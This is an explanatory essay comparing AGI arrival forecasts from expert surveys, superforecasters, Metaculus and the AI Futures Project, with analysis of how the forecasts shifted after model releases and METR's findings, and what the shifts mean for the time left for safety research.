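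AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, before the release of DeepSeek's R1 and later models. The median forecast had moved to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10 per cent of the people invited replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the answers. It thinks the sample contains too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less in the venues where it finds respondents.

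The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's forecast for when was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2047.

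News reports often quote the 2050 date without the condition that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't, the probability of AGI is about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, and it reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they are products of medians that may come from different people.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, expect AGI much sooner. In early 2026 they gave it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

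The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, in April 2025. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

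Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the increase, which alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated histories from their own model that matched this figure. In those histories, the median arrival date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

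The February date is fragile because it comes from a small and unusual part of the model's range. Three months earlier, such a speed-up had less than a 4 per cent chance under even the most aggressive version of the model. The date also depends on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors.

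### What counts as arrival

Forecasts in the AI Impacts survey varied greatly with the wording of the question. Researchers gave 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Machines that met the first description could presumably do every job, so the dates should be close together. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year difference.

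| Event | Even odds or better by | Research time from the end of 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines could automate every occupation | 2098 | About 71 years | Portfolio |
| Most of an expert panel agrees AGI exists | Late 2050s | About 31 years | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | About 15 years | Portfolio |
| AGI, as Metaculus defines it | 2033 | About 6 years | TechBullion |
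| Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | A year or less | Lifland and colleagues |

FRI defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, so an AI that a company kept for its own research would not count, however capable it was. Safety researchers could therefore run out of time well before the panel agreed that AGI had arrived.

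Cybernews polled 103 researchers online in October 2026 using a looser definition of AGI, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent said AGI already existed and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. But 52 per cent thought it would require a fundamental discovery.

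Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists several other events that people may mean by "timelines", including the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. That is the most relevant deadline for safety research, but it is hard to ask about in a survey because people could pass it without noticing. The economic effects of AI are easier to observe but may come much later. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives only even odds that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90 per cent of them.

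### The chance of having only a few years

A median date doesn't show the chance of an early arrival, which would hurt safety research most. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in FRI's first forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so choosing better experts would not remove the uncertainty.

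Alexander's own published forecast gives a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. If each date means the end of the year and the chance rises evenly in between, it grows by about 3.6 percentage points a year from 2027 to 2034. The chance that safety researchers have three years or less from the end of 2026 is then the chance of AGI by the end of 2029, which is 25 + 2 × 3.6, or about 32 per cent.

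| Research time, counted from the end of 2026 | AGI arrives before the end of | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 years | 2029 | 32% |
| Under 5 years | 2031 | 39% |
| Under 10 years | 2036 | 55% |

Assuming a constant yearly risk between his dates, instead of an even rise, changes these figures by less than two points.

His median arrival date is eight years away, but a five-year safety project that starts now still has about a two-in-five chance of finishing too late, a risk that a team planning only for the median would miss.

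Under the same distribution, a release that brought every possible arrival date forward by six months would raise the chance of AGI arriving before the end of a five-year project by about 1.8 percentage points. A speed-up of 16 weeks, Habryka's highest estimate for ChatGPT, would add about 1.1 points, and one of four weeks, Christiano's highest, would add about 0.3. These averages look small because most of the possible dates are well before or well after the end of the project. If AGI is two years away, though, a 16-week speed-up removes 15 per cent of the time left.

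The choice of forecaster makes a much larger difference. FRI's experts imply a less than 20 per cent chance that AGI, as they define it, arrives within ten years. The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35 per cent chance that a similar system arrives in little more than a year.

### Whether dates moved after major releases

The AI Impacts median shifted by 12 years between the two surveys. ChatGPT launched in that period, but so did GPT-4, LLaMA and Llama 2. The respondents also changed. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six conferences and journals in its latest survey.

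Expert forecasts have moved less over the longer term than the recent shifts suggest. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave even odds that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by a date between 2040 and 2050. The latest AI Impacts median, 2042, falls within that range. The large shift after 2022 therefore partly returned the AI Impacts series to dates that another group had given a decade earlier. Because the surveys sampled different groups, this does not show that any individual's view stayed the same.

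The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gives better evidence of how individuals respond, because it asked the same people the same question twice. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, despite the release of GPT-5 and many other models between the surveys. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

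New AI releases do not always lead forecasters to predict earlier dates. In December 2025, four months after GPT-5 came out, the AI Futures Project published a forecasting model that predicted an "automated coder" in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. An automated coder is an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, says these dates are about four years later than those in the group's earlier model, and attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips that the earlier model had treated less fully.

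The AI Futures Project then moved its dates earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved project head Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's dates moved only slightly in August, then much more in November.

Metaculus also has a question about a weaker form of AGI. Its median date has moved later despite several major releases, and was August 2028 as of July 2026. This may be partly because a single system has to meet all the criteria, which include passing a Turing test and learning the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and developers have little commercial reason to build such a system. The date can therefore move later even while AI improves quickly at more useful work.

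The sharpest recent shift in forecasts followed METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, rather than a product launch. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi thought people should have made a large part of this change months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing similar progress. He also thought some were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

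### Two meanings of shorter timelines

A release can lead forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner, either by revealing that AI was already further along than people thought or by making it progress faster. Only faster progress reduces the time available for safety research. Learning that AI was further along corrects people's estimate of the time they had, and could even help safety researchers by showing them that their work is urgent.

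The AI Impacts surveys don't show whether the median forecast for advanced AI moved earlier because respondents expected faster progress or because they thought less progress remained. The median was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 37 years away, and 2047 in the 2023 survey, 24 years away. Suppose the 2022 median meant 37 units of progress at one unit a year. By 2023, 36 units should have remained. The new median could mean that respondents expected those 36 units to take 24 years, at 1.5 units a year, or that they thought only 24 units remained at the old rate.

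| What respondents might have concluded | Progress still needed | Speed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unexpected | 36 units | 1 unit a year | 2059 |
| AI was already further along | 24 units | 1 unit a year | 2047 |
| AI was now progressing faster | 36 units | 1.5 units a year | 2047 |

In the second row, ChatGPT did not shorten the time available for safety research. In the third, researchers lost 12 years, but the survey does not show whether ChatGPT, better chips or something else caused the faster progress. Respondents could also have held a mixture of the views in these two rows.

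The November shift is a clearer case of forecasts changing because of new information about earlier progress. Forecasters learned from METR's study that Anthropic had been progressing faster for about a year, mostly with help from models it had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident a faster increase in training computation had not caused the acceleration. This counts against the idea that a sudden rush of investment made Anthropic's models improve faster, although revenue and investment still paid for the computing power that its researchers and their AI tools used.

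A revelation about current AI capabilities can also give forecasters a good reason to expect faster progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that its author came to believe AI was further along than he had thought and needed less capability to be useful, so he also expected it to speed up AI research more that year. One piece of news can therefore change a forecast twice, by raising estimates of both current capabilities and the pace of progress, even if it has no effect on developers.

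Conditional forecasts only partly show what an event would cause. In a pilot survey with FRI, described in METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect under several hypothetical conditions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that such answers can mislead because they reflect both what the event would cause and whatever else it would reveal.

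Suppose forecasters expect AGI in 2032 if a small developer's open-weight model matches the frontier next year, and in 2035 if none does. The three-year difference would not measure the effect of releasing the weights, because the developer's success would itself be evidence that strong AI is easier to build than people thought. AGI would then probably be closer whether or not the developer published the weights. It would be better to ask forecasters how the arrival date would differ if a coin toss decided whether the weights were published, with everything known up to the day of release held fixed. None of the main surveys includes such a question.

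### Open models and investment in the forecasts

Most detailed scenarios leave out open models. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”…* points out that *AI 2027* mentions open source once, as a subject some activists discuss, and never mentions open models. The essay mainly objects that this omission hides the danger of misuse. If open models are a year behind closed ones, the abilities that alarm the scenario's fictional company in early 2028 would be available to almost anyone by early 2029.

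Kokotajlo replied that a minor laboratory might well publish such a model in 2028, but that by then an army of superintelligences would probably detect and stop any terrorists who used it. He was not confident about this, and added that the scenario had very limited space. His answer depends on AI improving so fast after it takes over AI research that a developer one year behind would be far outclassed. The omission matters more if improvement is slower.

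Neither side of this exchange asks whether open models would help the leading developers reach AGI sooner. A commenter came closer to this question, observing that reasoning was surprisingly cheap to add to existing models. One team had spent $4,500 to make a small open model competitive with frontier systems in high-school mathematics. If the last step towards AGI were similarly cheap, many more groups could take it using published weights. The evidence on distillation makes this less likely, since narrow skills are much easier to add to a small model than broad ability.

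*AI 2027* describes a race between an American company and a Chinese one about six months behind. The AI Futures Project later judged that gap basically right, since an analysis of ECI scores put it at about seven months. But the scenario cannot show how much the race speeds up AI, because it includes no version without the race for comparison.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use revenue as one of three ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. They observe that the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, guess how much revenue would correspond to an automated coder, and work back to a date. They treat revenue as a sign of capability, so extra revenue in the model does not buy more chips or make the next AI arrive sooner.

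Their preferred method is based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The calculation has no term for open models, investment or competition, although all three could affect the doubling time.

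The group's full model takes computing power as an input, and since August it has also simulated the leading company's training runs. This lets the forecasters estimate how much a policy that reduced computing power would delay AI. They could use the same method to estimate the effect of losing commercial revenue if they knew how much computing power that revenue had paid for. Brendan Halstead noted that the model's inputs had not changed since December 2025 and that he now expected companies to spend more than they do in the model.

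The Direct Approach, an older model from Epoch AI, estimates how much computation transformative AI would need and when developers could afford it, given their spending on training, the price of computing and improvements in methods. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that, with Epoch's default inputs, the median date for transformative AI was 2036, with a 70 per cent chance by 2050.

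A simple example shows how such a model could isolate the effect of investment. Suppose advanced AI needs 1,000 times today's effective computation, better chips and methods increase effective computation fourfold each year, and spending doubles each year. Effective computation then grows eightfold a year and reaches the target in 3.3 years. If the spread of commercial AI caused half of the growth in spending, measured on a logarithmic scale, spending would grow only 1.4-fold a year without it. Reaching the target would then take 4.0 years, so the spread of AI would have shortened the time available for safety research by about eight months. The share of spending growth to remove is uncertain and has to be estimated separately from the model.

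### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated AI on tests with clear scores. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gathered 169 experts and superforecasters for a four-month tournament, and Hadshar (2023) later examined their forecasts in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent (FRI, 2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

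The 2026 panel also underestimated the pace of progress. When its survey opened in April, the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated a horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

AI has improved at forecasting faster than the forecaster Nate Silver expected. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports that Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In July 2026, FRI announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The newsletter's author, who works with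 an AI forecasting company, cautions that recent tournaments were not strict head-to-head tests.

Predictions of broad human-level ability have more often been too early. Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei saying at Davos that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated Anthropic's similar prediction in checkable terms and judged it unlikely to come true.

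*AI 2027* overestimated the pace of some developments and underestimated that of others. An early assessment quoted by Second Thoughts put AI's speedup of software research at only 17 per cent of the scenario's prediction for that date, and the leading laboratories' revenue at 80 per cent. Revenue later overtook the prediction. By August the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace overall, though the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario had expected.

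Three months later, METR's study implied that AI's speed-up of research, previously the measure furthest behind the scenario, was five months ahead of it. Either the speed-up grew very quickly or the earlier estimates were too low. Zvi notes that METR's own staff had not expected this result, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

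These results do not show which forecasters are right about superintelligence, because the questions resolved so far are mostly about tests, where AI is strongest, or about the earliest predicted dates, which were the most likely to fail. A median forecast of 2042 cannot be scored yet. But forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to give the early dates more weight than they get in the large surveys, especially as the latest AI Impacts answers are two years old and few of the respondents have seen the unreleased models.
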